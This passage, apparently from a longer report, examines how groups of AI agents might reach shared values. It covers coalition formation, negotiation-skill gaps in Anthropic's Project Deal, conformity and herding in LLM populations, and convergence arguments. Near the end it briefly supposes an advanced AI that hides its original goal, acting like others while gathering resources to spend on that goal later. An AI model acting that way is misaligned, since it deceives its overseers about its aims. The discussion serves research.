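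Now an agent with a power of 6 joins, which brings the total to 18. Any three of the four agents have a majority, and any three would also be stable, since no member would have more than half of the trio's power. The agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 would each get their largest share by joining together, because their powers add up to only 12. The agent with 3, for example, would get 3/12 of the resources, but 3/13 or less in a trio that included the agent with 6. So the three of them throw out the strongest agent.

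| Powers present | Coalition that lasts | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | Nobody |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 | 3, 4, 5 |

More power helps an agent only if it is enough to win alone, as a power of 13 is, or if the others still need the agent's support. Adding a weak agent can also greatly change the outcome. When an agent with a power of 2 joins the original three, the agents with powers of 3 and 4 can form a stable trio with it and no longer need the agent with a power of 5. That agent, the strongest of the original three, then loses everything, although nobody's goals or power have changed.

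Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when members are almost equally powerful, only coalitions of certain sizes can last: 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. In a group of four, three members can throw out the fourth and form a stable trio. In a group of seven, a majority needs at least four members, and no group of four, five or six is stable, so all seven stay. If one of the seven left, three more could therefore lose their places.

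Their model assumes that all the agents are present from the start. If they meet in sequence instead, the outcome can depend on the order. For example, agents A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and all three survive if they meet together. If A and B meet before C appears, B eliminates A and then loses to C. If winners also took over the losers' power, B would grow to 7 after beating A and would then beat C. But if B and C met first, C would win and then beat A.

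Binding mergers would also change the result. The agents with powers of 3 and 4 could merge irreversibly, with fixed weights of 3 to 4, so that neither had to fear the other afterwards. Their combined power of 7 would let them exclude the agent with 5. Their shares would rise from 3/12 and 4/12 to 3/7 and 4/7, and each would prefer the other as a partner because the agent with 5 would claim a larger share. The ability to keep promises, which makes the values handshake possible, would here let two agents exclude a third whose goal all three would otherwise have served.

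### Stronger models in a real market

AI agents may also differ in negotiating skill, which Nash's theory assumes is equal. The best evidence on this from a market with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell personal belongings for them. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone.

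Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People exchanged the goods after only one of the runs, an all-Opus run in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Since the same items were on sale in every run, Anthropic could compare what different models got for them.

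| Measure | Advantage of Opus over Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |

The average price was about $20, so the advantage was worth roughly 12 or 13% of the average price to either a buyer or a seller. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The estimates come only from completed deals, and Anthropic cautions that they may overstate the effect on price if Opus was also better at finding promising buyers and sellers.

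The instructions people gave their agents mattered less than which model the agents ran on. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect, and buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay less.

The employees apparently didn't notice when they had a weaker agent. They rated the fairness of individual deals before learning which model had represented them, on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. That gap could easily be chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. The similar fairness ratings are stronger evidence that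 people didn't notice a difference, though they may find it hard to judge a price when they can't see what a better negotiator would have got.

These prices show that negotiating skill can shift the division of gains when the goods and the owners' wishes stay the same. They don't show how much of the available gain Opus captured, since that depends on the highest price each buyer would have paid and the lowest each seller would have accepted. A good price also doesn't mean the agent understood what its owner valued. One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned.

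Skill could matter more in a negotiation over values than in a sale. The owner of the folding bike would have lost $27 once by having the weaker agent. If a weaker negotiator accepted too little weight for its goal in a merged agent, that goal would get too little weight in every later decision. The bad deal would also be harder to discover, because there would be no prices to compare.

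## Conformity and chance in populations of language models

Agents can also come to share priorities without bargaining or voting. If they conform to what others have chosen, a small early lead can become a lasting majority. Conformity appeared on a small scale in the moral debates, where GPT-4.1 usually went along with Claude if Claude spoke first. Researchers have since studied it in much larger groups, in experiments on opinions, song recommendations and names, but none of these groups negotiated over values.

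### Conformity and intrinsic bias in one formula

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put 50 copies of one language model in a group and gave each copy one of two opposing opinions, such as globalism or nationalism. At each step they picked a copy at random, showed it the opinions of the other 49 and asked it to choose one to support. The copy had no memory and didn't see its own previous opinion. The prompt gave no arguments for either side and no reward for agreeing. They tested nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political, with a few everyday pairs such as cats and dogs.

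Let m be the current majority, meaning the number of agents who support opinion A minus the number who support B, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when everybody supports B, to 1, when everybody supports A. For almost all models and pairs, the chance that an agent chose A was close to

P = ½ (1 + tanh[b(m + h)])

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so P always lies between 0 and 1. The curve rises steeply near zero and flattens out at both ends. The number b is the agent's conformity, and h is its intrinsic bias, the leaning it has apart from what others choose. A positive h favors A. Because the formula adds h to m, a bias of 0.1 affects an agent's choice as much as moving 5% of the group from B to A.

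Suppose b = 2 and h = 0.1. If the group is evenly split, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. If 40 of the 50 agents support B, m is −0.6 and the agent chooses A only 12% of the time, although it still leans towards A.

### When a group has two stable outcomes

To see where such a group settles, count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1. The next agent's expected choice is then P − (1 − P), which equals tanh[b(m + h)]. If this is higher than m, the group tends to move towards A, and if it is lower, towards B. The group stays where it is, on average, only if

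m = tanh[b(m + h)]

With b = 2 and h = 0.1, this equation has three solutions, at about 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. The middle one is a tipping point, where about 40% of the agents support A. Above it, the group tends to move to the first solution, where 99% support A. Below it, the group tends to move to the third, where 97% support B, even though every agent has the same leaning towards A in both cases.

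A solution is stable if the group tends to return to it after a small push, which requires the right-hand side of the equation to change by less than m does. At a solution, the slope of the right-hand side is b(1 − m²). If b is 1 or less, this slope can't exceed 1, and the group has only one stable outcome. If b is more than 1 and h is zero, there are two. As h rises from zero, the stable outcome on the B side and the tipping point move towards each other. They meet when the slope is exactly 1, at m = −√(1 − 1/b), and then both disappear. Putting this value of m into the equation gives the largest bias that still allows two stable outcomes:

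√(1 − 1/b) − (1/b) × artanh √(1 − 1/b)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For b = 2, this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A group with a bias of 0.3 would therefore drift to A even if everybody started on B. For b = 3 the limit is about 0.43, so stronger conformity can override a stronger bias.

De Marzo and colleagues estimated b and h for every model and pair. More than 60% of the pairs fell in the region with two stable outcomes for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B conformed less, so fewer of their pairs fell in that region. To check the formula, they started groups with 95% of the agents on the side that the model leaned against, using 20 pairs for each model and ten runs for each pair. The formula correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed on that side from those on which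 they moved back to the side the model favored.

Gemma 3 27B agents could settle on either side of some pairs, including "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification". From an even split, the group consistently moved to gender self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, the outcome varied by chance from run to run. When 45 started there, almost every run stayed with it. But on renewable energy against fossil fuels, the group ended up supporting renewable energy from every starting point.

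De Marzo and colleagues also exposed some groups to a temporary outside influence. On a pair with two stable outcomes, a group could keep its new opinion after the influence ended, but on a pair with only one, it went back. No agent remembered the influence, but each saw a majority and tended to join it. In Page's terms, the process is state-dependent, because only the current count affects what happens next. A group of 50 has 51 possible counts, and chance could in principle move it from any count to any other, so by the ergodic theorem its early history must eventually stop mattering, though in practice that can take a very long time.

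De Marzo and colleagues call the disfavored outcome "collective misalignment". They compare it with what the same group chooses when it starts evenly split, so the term doesn't imply that the outcome is worse by human standards. The agents' own leanings don't change, and an agent from such a group would give its usual answer if asked alone.

The formula fitted well under five wordings of the prompt, but the wording changed b and h enough to move some pairs from one region to the other. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed level or rose slightly with size, while bias tended to weaken. The models had their reasoning switched off or set to a minimum and were given no arguments, so they had little information besides other agents' opinions.

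### The Music Lab experiments

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published Music Lab, an experiment on whether popularity in human groups reflects quality or luck. Participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs online and download the ones they liked. In eight parallel "worlds", participants saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. In a ninth, they saw no counts, so the downloads there measured each song's appeal when people judged independently. The researchers ran the experiment once with the songs in a random grid and once with a list sorted by downloads. In both versions, success was more unequal and less predictable in the worlds with counts, especially when the list was sorted.

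Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated this design with 13 language models. Each model had 17 worlds of its own:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts
- eight worlds of 720 agents each, who saw the counts beside a randomly ordered list
- eight worlds of 720 agents each, who saw the counts beside a list sorted by popularity

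This makes 12,960 agents for each model and 168,480 in total. Each agent had a profile with an age, a gender, a country and two favorite genres. The agent looked at the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. The next agent in that world saw the updated counts. Each agent acted only once, and agents exchanged no messages.

Seeing the counts moved every model away from its independent judgment. Hashemi and colleagues measured this divergence by adding up p × log(p/q) over all songs, where p is a song's share of the recommendations in a world with counts and q is its share in the independent world. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure with randomly ordered lists and four times with sorted lists. With sorted lists, GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did in Music Lab, and the small Gemma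 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

The worlds also diverged from one another. When a model's agents judged independently, two random halves of them gave each song almost the same share. When agents saw counts, a song could do well in one world and poorly in the next. All 13 models were less predictable than people when songs were listed in random order. When lists were sorted, ten still were, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable. Each world had its own randomly generated profiles, so the differences between worlds reflect chance in both who arrived early and what each agent chose.

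### The first thirty agents

Hashemi and colleagues then measured how well the first 30 agents in a world predicted what the other 690 would recommend. They compared this with how well the independent world predicted the shares in the worlds with counts. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no match.

| | Independent world, random lists | Independent world, sorted lists | First 30, random lists | First 30, sorted lists |
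|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

A song that most agents like will do well among both early and late agents, so we should expect their choices to match somewhat even without any influence. But if taste alone drove the results, a sample of 1,440 agents should predict them better than a sample of 30. This happened only for GPT-5, and only with random lists. At the other extreme, Gemma 3 4B's first 30 agents predicted the rest almost perfectly with sorted lists (0.998), while its independent judgment predicted very little (0.12).

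People were better than the language models at recovering from a misleading start. A later reanalysis of Music Lab split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. The later half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of the 16 worlds. When Hashemi and colleagues did the same for the language models, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it. With sorted lists, the average change was close to zero. They note that the rankings might still have corrected themselves in longer runs.

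The comparison with people is rough because the agents read lyrics instead of listening to music, recommended songs instead of downloading them, and always chose exactly four. Unlike most models, people also strongly favored songs near the top of a list even when the order was random. Part of the human response to sorted lists may therefore have been a response to position instead of popularity, so the gap between people and models may be larger than it looks.

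Models with higher scores on a general intelligence index diverged less from their independent judgment, with a rank correlation of −0.85 for sorted lists and −0.55 for random ones. They were also more predictable relative to their own independent worlds, but they didn't reliably correct themselves over time. Letting agents of every model consider 12 songs instead of four reduced the effects but didn't remove them.

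### Naming games and the size of the group

Unlike songs, which can differ in quality, the options in a naming game are equally good, and agents only need to agree on one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran such games with four models from Meta and Anthropic, in groups of 24 copies of one model. In each encounter, two randomly picked agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters, and the prompt never mentioned a wider group.

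All four models settled on a single letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Larger groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. The winning letter varied from run to run, but some letters won much more often than others. For two of the models, this unevenness appeared even though single agents with no history showed no significant preference among the ten letters.

Ashery and colleagues traced this bias to how agents respond to their own history. In a game with only the letters M and Q, agents started out neutral. After one success they almost always repeated their letter, and after one failure they almost always switched. A difference between the letters appeared at the third encounter. Agents that had failed first with M against Q and then with Q against M chose M next about 85% of the time. Agents that had failed in the opposite order chose Q only 45% of the time. M therefore spread faster,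 but a test of a single agent without any history would have missed this bias.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how the result depends on the number of agents. They used four models and 11 pairs of words. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent has only 1,365 possible memories, so they recorded how likely the model was to choose each word given each memory. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups of many thousands of agents.

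Small groups could often settle on either word, depending on early luck. As groups grew, one word won more and more often, until beyond a certain size it won every time. Two agents were enough for one model and pair of words, but for another, chance still mattered in groups of nearly 10,000.

A simpler process helps show why group size matters. Suppose each agent independently chooses A with a probability of 60%, and then everyone adopts the majority's choice. A group of 5 ends up with A 68% of the time, a group of 25 85% of the time, and a group of 101 about 98% of the time. Chance differences between individual choices average out as the group grows, so even a mild leaning towards A makes a large group almost certain to adopt it.

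In the naming game, however, a group can settle on a different word from the one its agents prefer at the start. A Llama agent with no history preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more were more likely to settle on "gay". Single agents of all four models had nearly the same leaning between "her" and "his", yet groups settled on "her" for two of the models and "his" for the other two. The responses to history that Ashery and colleagues found can explain such reversals, because agents soon have a history, and their initial leaning then matters less. A few large Llama groups never settled on one word.

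Making a group larger can therefore remove the effect of chance without making the outcome reflect what its members would have chosen alone. Flint and colleagues' analysis also shows that, for some models and word pairs, agreement on either word is stable. Large groups all reach the same word because they all start with empty memories. If most agents in a large group were already using the other word at the start, the group could stay with that word.

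### When bias is stronger than conformity

Other experiments found much less influence between agents. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed copies of three small models on a square grid. Each agent held the answer "yes" or "no", saw the answers of its four nearest neighbors and said which answer it wanted. The answers did not refer to any question.

De Nobili fitted a formula of the same form as De Marzo and colleagues', in which the chance of choosing "yes" is

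½ (1 + tanh[H + Jk])

Here k is the number of neighbors who hold "yes" minus the number who hold "no", J is the influence of each neighbor, and H is the effect of the agent's own bias. In all three models, H was much larger than J at the settings where the groups agreed strongly. Neighbors had the most influence in Llama 3.1 8B at the least random setting, where J was about 0.35 and H was about 2.8. If all four neighbors held the answer that an agent leaned against, the combined effect would fall from 2.8 to 1.4, and the agent would still choose its preferred answer about 94% of the time. In Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the neighbors had almost no effect at any setting.

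These groups often agreed strongly, but mostly because every agent had the same bias. De Nobili points out that such agreement is no better evidence than repeated answers from one agent. The shared bias also limits path dependence, since the group drifts to the same answer from nearly any starting point.

### Predictable cascades and repeated friendships

Even when agents influence one another, the result may be predictable. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, connected 1,000 copies of Mistral 7B in networks and gave some of them a political post to share. Each of the others learned how many of its contacts had shared the post and decided whether to share it too. An agent that declined got another chance to share whenever that number rose.

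They first tested a single agent, asking it 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers. Let f(s) be the chance that an agent shares when s of its contacts have. By the time s contacts have shared, one after another, the chance that the agent has joined them is

1 − [1 − f(1)] × [1 − f(2)] × … × [1 − f(s)]

This depends on how many contacts have shared but not on which shared first. Using these measurements, Baumann and Starnini predicted the average cascade size in the full networks and the number of initial sharers at which a post suddenly reached most agents.

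Baumann and Starnini's prediction worked only if they measured the response separately for each number of contacts. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of its 100 contacts had, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Earlier researchers had mostly measured a single response in fully mixed groups. Applying that one response to every agent in an uneven network can badly mispredict which posts spread.

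The agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so a close match is unsurprising. Starting conditions still play a large role, because near a tipping point a few more initial sharers can turn a small cascade into a very large one, even when a formula predicts the jump.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, gave agents far more freedom. Fifty agents with fixed personalities and growing memories could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats, with no task to complete. The researchers ran this world ten times from the same start, so they could separate patterns that recur from accidents, which isn't possible with a single run of a town in *Emergence World*.

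Of 37 measures of the network and the agents' behavior, 32 were stable across the ten runs. In every run, agents contacted many others at first and then kept up regular contact with only a few. The number of pairs that formed in at least five of the ten runs was 2.7 times what chance would produce, after allowing for how sociable each agent was. Alisch and colleagues found this with only one model and one set of personalities, and it did not hold in the other set-ups they tested.

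Their measures describe who talks to whom, and a network could have the same shape in every run even if its members reached different conclusions. Another of their experiments suggests that history can strongly affect individual agents. They gave agents the accumulated memories of a strongly authoritarian agent, or replaced the agents' personality instructions with that agent's. Either change moved an agent's answers on personality tests about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent's, and memory had a slightly larger effect. So two copies of an agent with the same initial instructions but different experiences may come to behave quite differently. However, all the swaps involved the same authoritarian agent, and other personalities might respond differently.

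### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments gave agents different information and varied different things between runs, which could explain much of the disagreement.

| | What an agent sees | Can it change its choice? | What varies between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | Everybody's current opinion | Yes | Starting majority, chance |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Running totals | No | Agents' profiles, chance |
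| Flint and colleagues | Its own last five encounters | Yes | Group size, chance |
| De Nobili | Four neighbors' answers | Yes | Randomness setting, grid size, chance |
| Baumann and Starnini | How many of its contacts have shared | Only from not sharing to sharing | Initial sharers, network, chance |
| Alisch and colleagues | Messages and its own memories | Yes | Chance |

Alisch and colleagues started every world in the same way, so their stable measures can't show what a different start would have done. De Marzo and colleagues deliberately varied the starting majority and found that it had an effect. Both results could be true of the same group.

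How long early choices last also depends on whether choices accumulate. In the music worlds, a recommendation stayed in the count permanently, much like a token in a Pólya urn. An unlucky start could fade only if many later agents chose differently, which the counts made less likely. In De Marzo and colleagues' groups, an agent's new opinion replaced its old one, so early choices could disappear within a few rounds unless conformity kept renewing them.

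De Marzo and colleagues' results differ from De Nobili's partly because of the choice of models. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and found that it conformed weakly, but De Nobili's didn't include the larger models that conformed most in De Marzo and colleagues' study. De Nobili's agents also saw only four neighbors instead of 49 other agents, and their answers weren't about anything, so a bias toward "yes" or "no" could easily dominate.

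The connections between agents can change the result even if the models and the task stay the same. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of seven agents judge whether news claims were true. When each GPT-4o agent was connected to all six others instead of two, the group agreed in 3.4 rounds instead of 5.1, and its accuracy rose from 79% to 85%. But Han and colleagues also report that denser connections raised the risk of confident agreement on a wrong answer. In the groups that produced these figures, the researchers set part of the conformity themselves by using a formula to combine each agent's judgment with its neighbors'. At equal confidence, an agent's own judgment had three times the weight of any single neighbor's, so two neighbors together counted for less than the agent itself and six counted for twice as much.

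The evidence on whether more capable models conform more is mixed. Hashemi and colleagues found that popularity influenced more capable models less, whereas De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models within a family tended to follow the majority more, although the effect was strong in only one of three families. The difference may come from the tasks. A capable model that reads a song's lyrics has a basis for its own judgment, but one that sees only a list of other agents' opinions may follow the list more closely because it reads it more carefully. Reasoning may also matter, since several of Hashemi and colleagues' most capable models reasoned before answering, which De Marzo and colleagues prevented or kept to a minimum. Testing the same models on both tasks, with and without reasoning, would help to separate these explanations.

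### Groups whose members lean in opposite directions

Each group in De Marzo and colleagues' study consisted of copies of one model, so all its members had the same bias. Agents with different values would have different biases. Suppose half of a group leans towards research with a bias of 0.3, the other half leans equally towards habitat, and b = 2 for everyone. The formula suggests that, at an even split, each agent would choose its own side 77% of the time. But the even split is unstable, because any small lead tends to grow. If research happens to get ahead, the group tends to settle with about 96% of its members supporting research, including 92% of those who lean towards habitat. If habitat gets ahead, the result is reversed, so chance would decide which side's priorities nearly the whole group supported.

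With opposite biases of 0.6 instead, the even split is stable and each side mostly keeps its own view. Chance then has little effect, but the group doesn't reach shared priorities, so its members would still have to bargain or vote. Both cases assume that agents respond only to numbers, as they did in De Marzo and colleagues' prompts. Agents that could argue, make offers or refuse to cooperate might behave differently.

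## Arguments that different starting points lead to the same values

Early luck would matter less if some later process pulled every group of agents towards the same outcome. Large populations do become predictable in some experiments, but mainly when they all start in the same state. There are four arguments that even groups with different starting points will end up in the same place. They rely on occasional mistakes, careful reflection, competition, and the similar design of AI systems.

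### Mistakes that dislodge old agreements

In 1993 the economist H. Peyton Young published a model of how two populations, such as landlords and tenants, might arrive at a customary division. Nobody in the model looks ahead or knows the other side's utilities. Each bargainer samples recent demands and, apart from occasional mistakes, makes the demand that would do best against them. Hwang, Lim and colleagues write in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* that Young showed the Nash bargaining solution emerges in the long run if mistakes are rare.

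Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, gives a smaller example with three possible contracts. Suppose ten research agents and ten habitat agents use these contracts to divide their gains:

| Contract | Each research agent gets | Each habitat agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 5 |

Agents from the two groups meet in random pairs. A pair gets the payoffs in the table if both name the same contract, and nothing otherwise. The groups take turns choosing, and each agent names the contract that would give it the highest payoff against the other group's latest choices. Once everybody names A, a habitat agent that switched to C alone would get nothing, so the habitat agents keep naming A.

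Suppose k research agents name B by mistake. A habitat agent can expect 3k/10 from naming B and (10 − k)/10 from naming A, so it switches to B if k is at least 3. The research agents follow on their next turn, moving the whole group to B. Three mistakes by habitat agents would also move the group from C to B. Leaving B takes four mistakes, because a habitat agent that already gets 3 has less to gain from switching to C.

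As mistakes become rarer, the share of time the group spends at B approaches 100%. Game theorists call such an outcome *stochastically stable*. B is also the Nash solution here, since 3 × 3 is more than 5 × 1. The table shows approximate results for different mistake rates.

| Chance of naming each wrong contract | Average wait to reach B from A or C | Average stay at B | Share of time at B |
|---|---|---|---|
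| 5% | 90 rounds | 470 rounds | 84% |
| 1% | 8,800 rounds | 250,000 rounds | 97% |
| 0.1% | 8.4 million rounds | 2.4 billion rounds | 99.7% |

Mistakes can move the system from any contract to any other, so the conditions of the ergodic theorem hold and the starting contract eventually stops mattering.

### How long the wait can be

Rarer mistakes favor B more strongly but also make the wait longer. Larger groups also wait longer. With 100 agents on each side, about a quarter of one side must make the same mistake at once to move the group to B. If each mistake has a 1% chance, the average wait is more than 10²⁶ rounds, or over 3 billion years at a billion rounds per second.

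Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, acknowledge that the wait for a population to switch to the favored option grows exponentially with its size when mistakes are rare enough. Arieli and Young (2016), in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, find that waits can grow this way in a much wider range of games. But Kreindler and Young show that above a critical rate of mistakes, the wait has an upper limit that doesn't depend on population size. With an initial error rate of about 5%, most agents in their model switch within about 20 to 50 rounds. Change can also be fast if agents deal mainly with a few neighbors, because a small cluster can switch by chance and then hold its position. These results concern a single population choosing between two options, so the waiting times may not carry over to bargaining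 between two groups.

Human bargainers in one experiment quickly settled on different divisions. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes a study by Gallo in which groups of six buyers bargained for 50 rounds with a computerised seller over 17 tokens. Eleven of the 13 groups settled on a customary share for the buyer, which ranged from 9 to 14 tokens. Buyers in a well-connected network demanded about 10% more than those in a network built around one central buyer. This difference is only about one token, so it can't explain the whole range. Longer runs might have brought the groups closer together.

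Lock-in could stop the process before it has time to work. If the research and habitat agents merge permanently while contract A is in force, no separate agents will remain to make the mistakes that would lead to a switch to contract B.

### Which mistakes the agents make

Even with unlimited time, the result depends on the kind of mistakes agents make. Hwang and colleagues compare four kinds in games where both sides get nothing unless they name the same contract.

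| | Agents may demand too much or too little | Agents err only by demanding more |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes equally likely | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Nash solution |
| Costlier mistakes less likely | A new "Logit" solution | Egalitarian solution |

All four solutions select B in the symmetric example, but they can differ when one side has more to gain than the other. In an experiment with human subjects, Hwang and colleagues could interpret 83% of departures from the best reply as deliberate attempts to get more. Subjects also departed from it less often when they had more to lose by doing so, so the researchers consider the egalitarian solution the most likely long-run norm.

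Hwang and Newton (2014), in *A classification of bargaining solutions by evolutionary origin*, give an example in which two sides can divide their gains 7–5, 6–6, 5–7 or 0–10. With one agent on each side, the long-run outcome is 6–6 if agents are less likely to make a mistake the more they would lose by it. With ten on each side, it is 7–5 under the same assumption and 5–7 if all mistakes are equally likely. Hwang and Newton add that each stable outcome could be the long-run result under some pattern of mistakes. Two societies of AI systems with the same goals could therefore settle on different divisions if their training led them to make different kinds of mistakes.

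In Young's account, a group also tends to get a smaller share if its members see smaller samples of past bargains, because a few high demands from the other side are enough to lower their expectations. With three or more bargainers, coalitions can form. *An Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Agastya, 1994) shows that under certain conditions, including increasing returns to cooperation, the long-run outcomes give every subgroup at least what it could get on its own.

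If this argument worked, it would show that history has no lasting effect on how agents with fixed goals divide their gains. The research agents and the habitat agents would still have different goals, and the division they reached might not be a good one. Young notes that people may come to see long-lasting norms as right and necessary even though chance produced them.

### Careful reflection

Reflection could change the goals themselves. Many moral disagreements are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements come from reasoning errors that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Superintelligent AI advisers could correct both factual and reasoning errors, and raise arguments that no human has thought of. If most moral disagreement came from such errors, careful reasoners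 would end up with similar values wherever they began.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill give this case some weight but doubt that it would bring most people to the same view. They think present agreement is a poor guide to later agreement, because people with very different values all want health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. Once technology has supplied both, someone who values pleasure might want a life of undifferentiated bliss, while someone who values satisfying preferences might see little good in that life because it would have hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

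Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as at least partly a random walk. People who start in the same place and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after 100 miles they could be far apart. Similarly, people today may agree partly because they have done so little reflecting.

The dispute is about whether good arguments would draw everyone towards the same view. A random walk illustrates why such a pull matters. Suppose two people start together and each takes one-metre steps in random directions. After n steps they are typically √(2n) metres apart, which is 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000. If each step also closes 10% of the distance to a fixed point that both share, the typical gap levels off at about 3 metres. If each is drawn to a different point instead, they end up about as far apart as those points are.

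Moral realists believe that there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinions. Such truths would give reflection a common target, but Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two ways people might still fail to act on them. People might find the correct view alien and refuse to act on it. Or, if believing it would automatically motivate them to act on it, they might avoid learning it.

If there are no such truths, people have less reason to converge. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted to maximise happiness, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of minds produce them most efficiently. They could also reflect differently, for example by giving different weight to simple theories and to their first intuitions. AI advisers with different training might increase their disagreement.

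People may also not want to act on what they would conclude after reflection. Someone choosing a birthday present for a partner might suspect that a million years of thought would lead them to give the money to strangers, but buy the present anyway. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might choose AI advisers the same way. An AI system built to maximise paperclips could correct all its factual errors and still have no reason to change its goal.

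If the argument did work, it would remove path dependence, because the agents would have no differences in values left to negotiate. But the shared view could still be mistaken. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this point about the spread of liberal values over the past few centuries. People who hold modern values will naturally regard a trend towards those values as progress, and the trend might have been different if another country had industrialised first. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that people whose values never converge could still gain a great deal by trading.

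### Competition

Competition could produce similar values even among agents that never reflect. Suppose two agents deal with each other repeatedly. Each gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If an agent's partner would never cooperate again after being cheated, the agent can get 5 points once by cheating, but then only 1 in every later round. Cooperating gives a higher expected total as long as the chance of another round is more than a half.

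On this view, human kindness, loyalty and anger at cheats are not arbitrary. They spread because groups that cooperated did better than groups that didn't, and competing AI systems might develop something similar for the same reason. However, this depends on several conditions:

- The agents have roughly equal power, so that others can band together against a bully.
- They can gain by working together.
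- They can communicate, and they remember how others have behaved.
- Cheating is possible, so trustworthiness is useful.
- They can't calculate the best action in every case, so they rely on general rules such as "don't steal".

AI systems might not meet these conditions. One system could become much stronger than all the others combined. Systems that could read one another's code might not need trust, and very capable ones might work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them. Even if all the conditions hold, a group's starting point can still affect which values it ends up with. In a group where every agent always cheats, an agent that cooperates alone gets a payoff of 0 instead of 1, so the group can keep cheating.

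Competition can also leave competitors different. Many species of plankton live in the same water and depend on the same sunlight. One reason is that a type of organism often does better when it is rare, because fewer rivals have adapted to it. This advantage could still lead to the same mixture of types from different starting points, much as Arthur's market split about evenly between two technologies when a technology's payoffs fell with use. But AI systems in such a mixture would hold many different values and would still have to negotiate.

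A more basic objection is that an advanced AI's competitive success could stop depending on its values. A sufficiently capable agent doesn't have to value hard work or growth for their own sake. It can do whatever wins resources now and spend them on its original goal later. A paperclip maximiser and a habitat agent could then behave almost identically for a long time while keeping different goals, so competition would not select between those goals.

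The usual reply is that an agent can follow this plan only if its future versions and successors keep its goal. Checking that a radically new design would keep the goal could take a lot of time and resources. An agent that accepted any powerful successor could skip the checks and expand faster, so competition might still favor some values over others. The strength of this pressure depends on how easily AI systems can verify their successors, which nobody knows yet. Path dependence might also persist under such pressure, since living things still carry traits from distant ancestors after hundreds of millions of years of competition.

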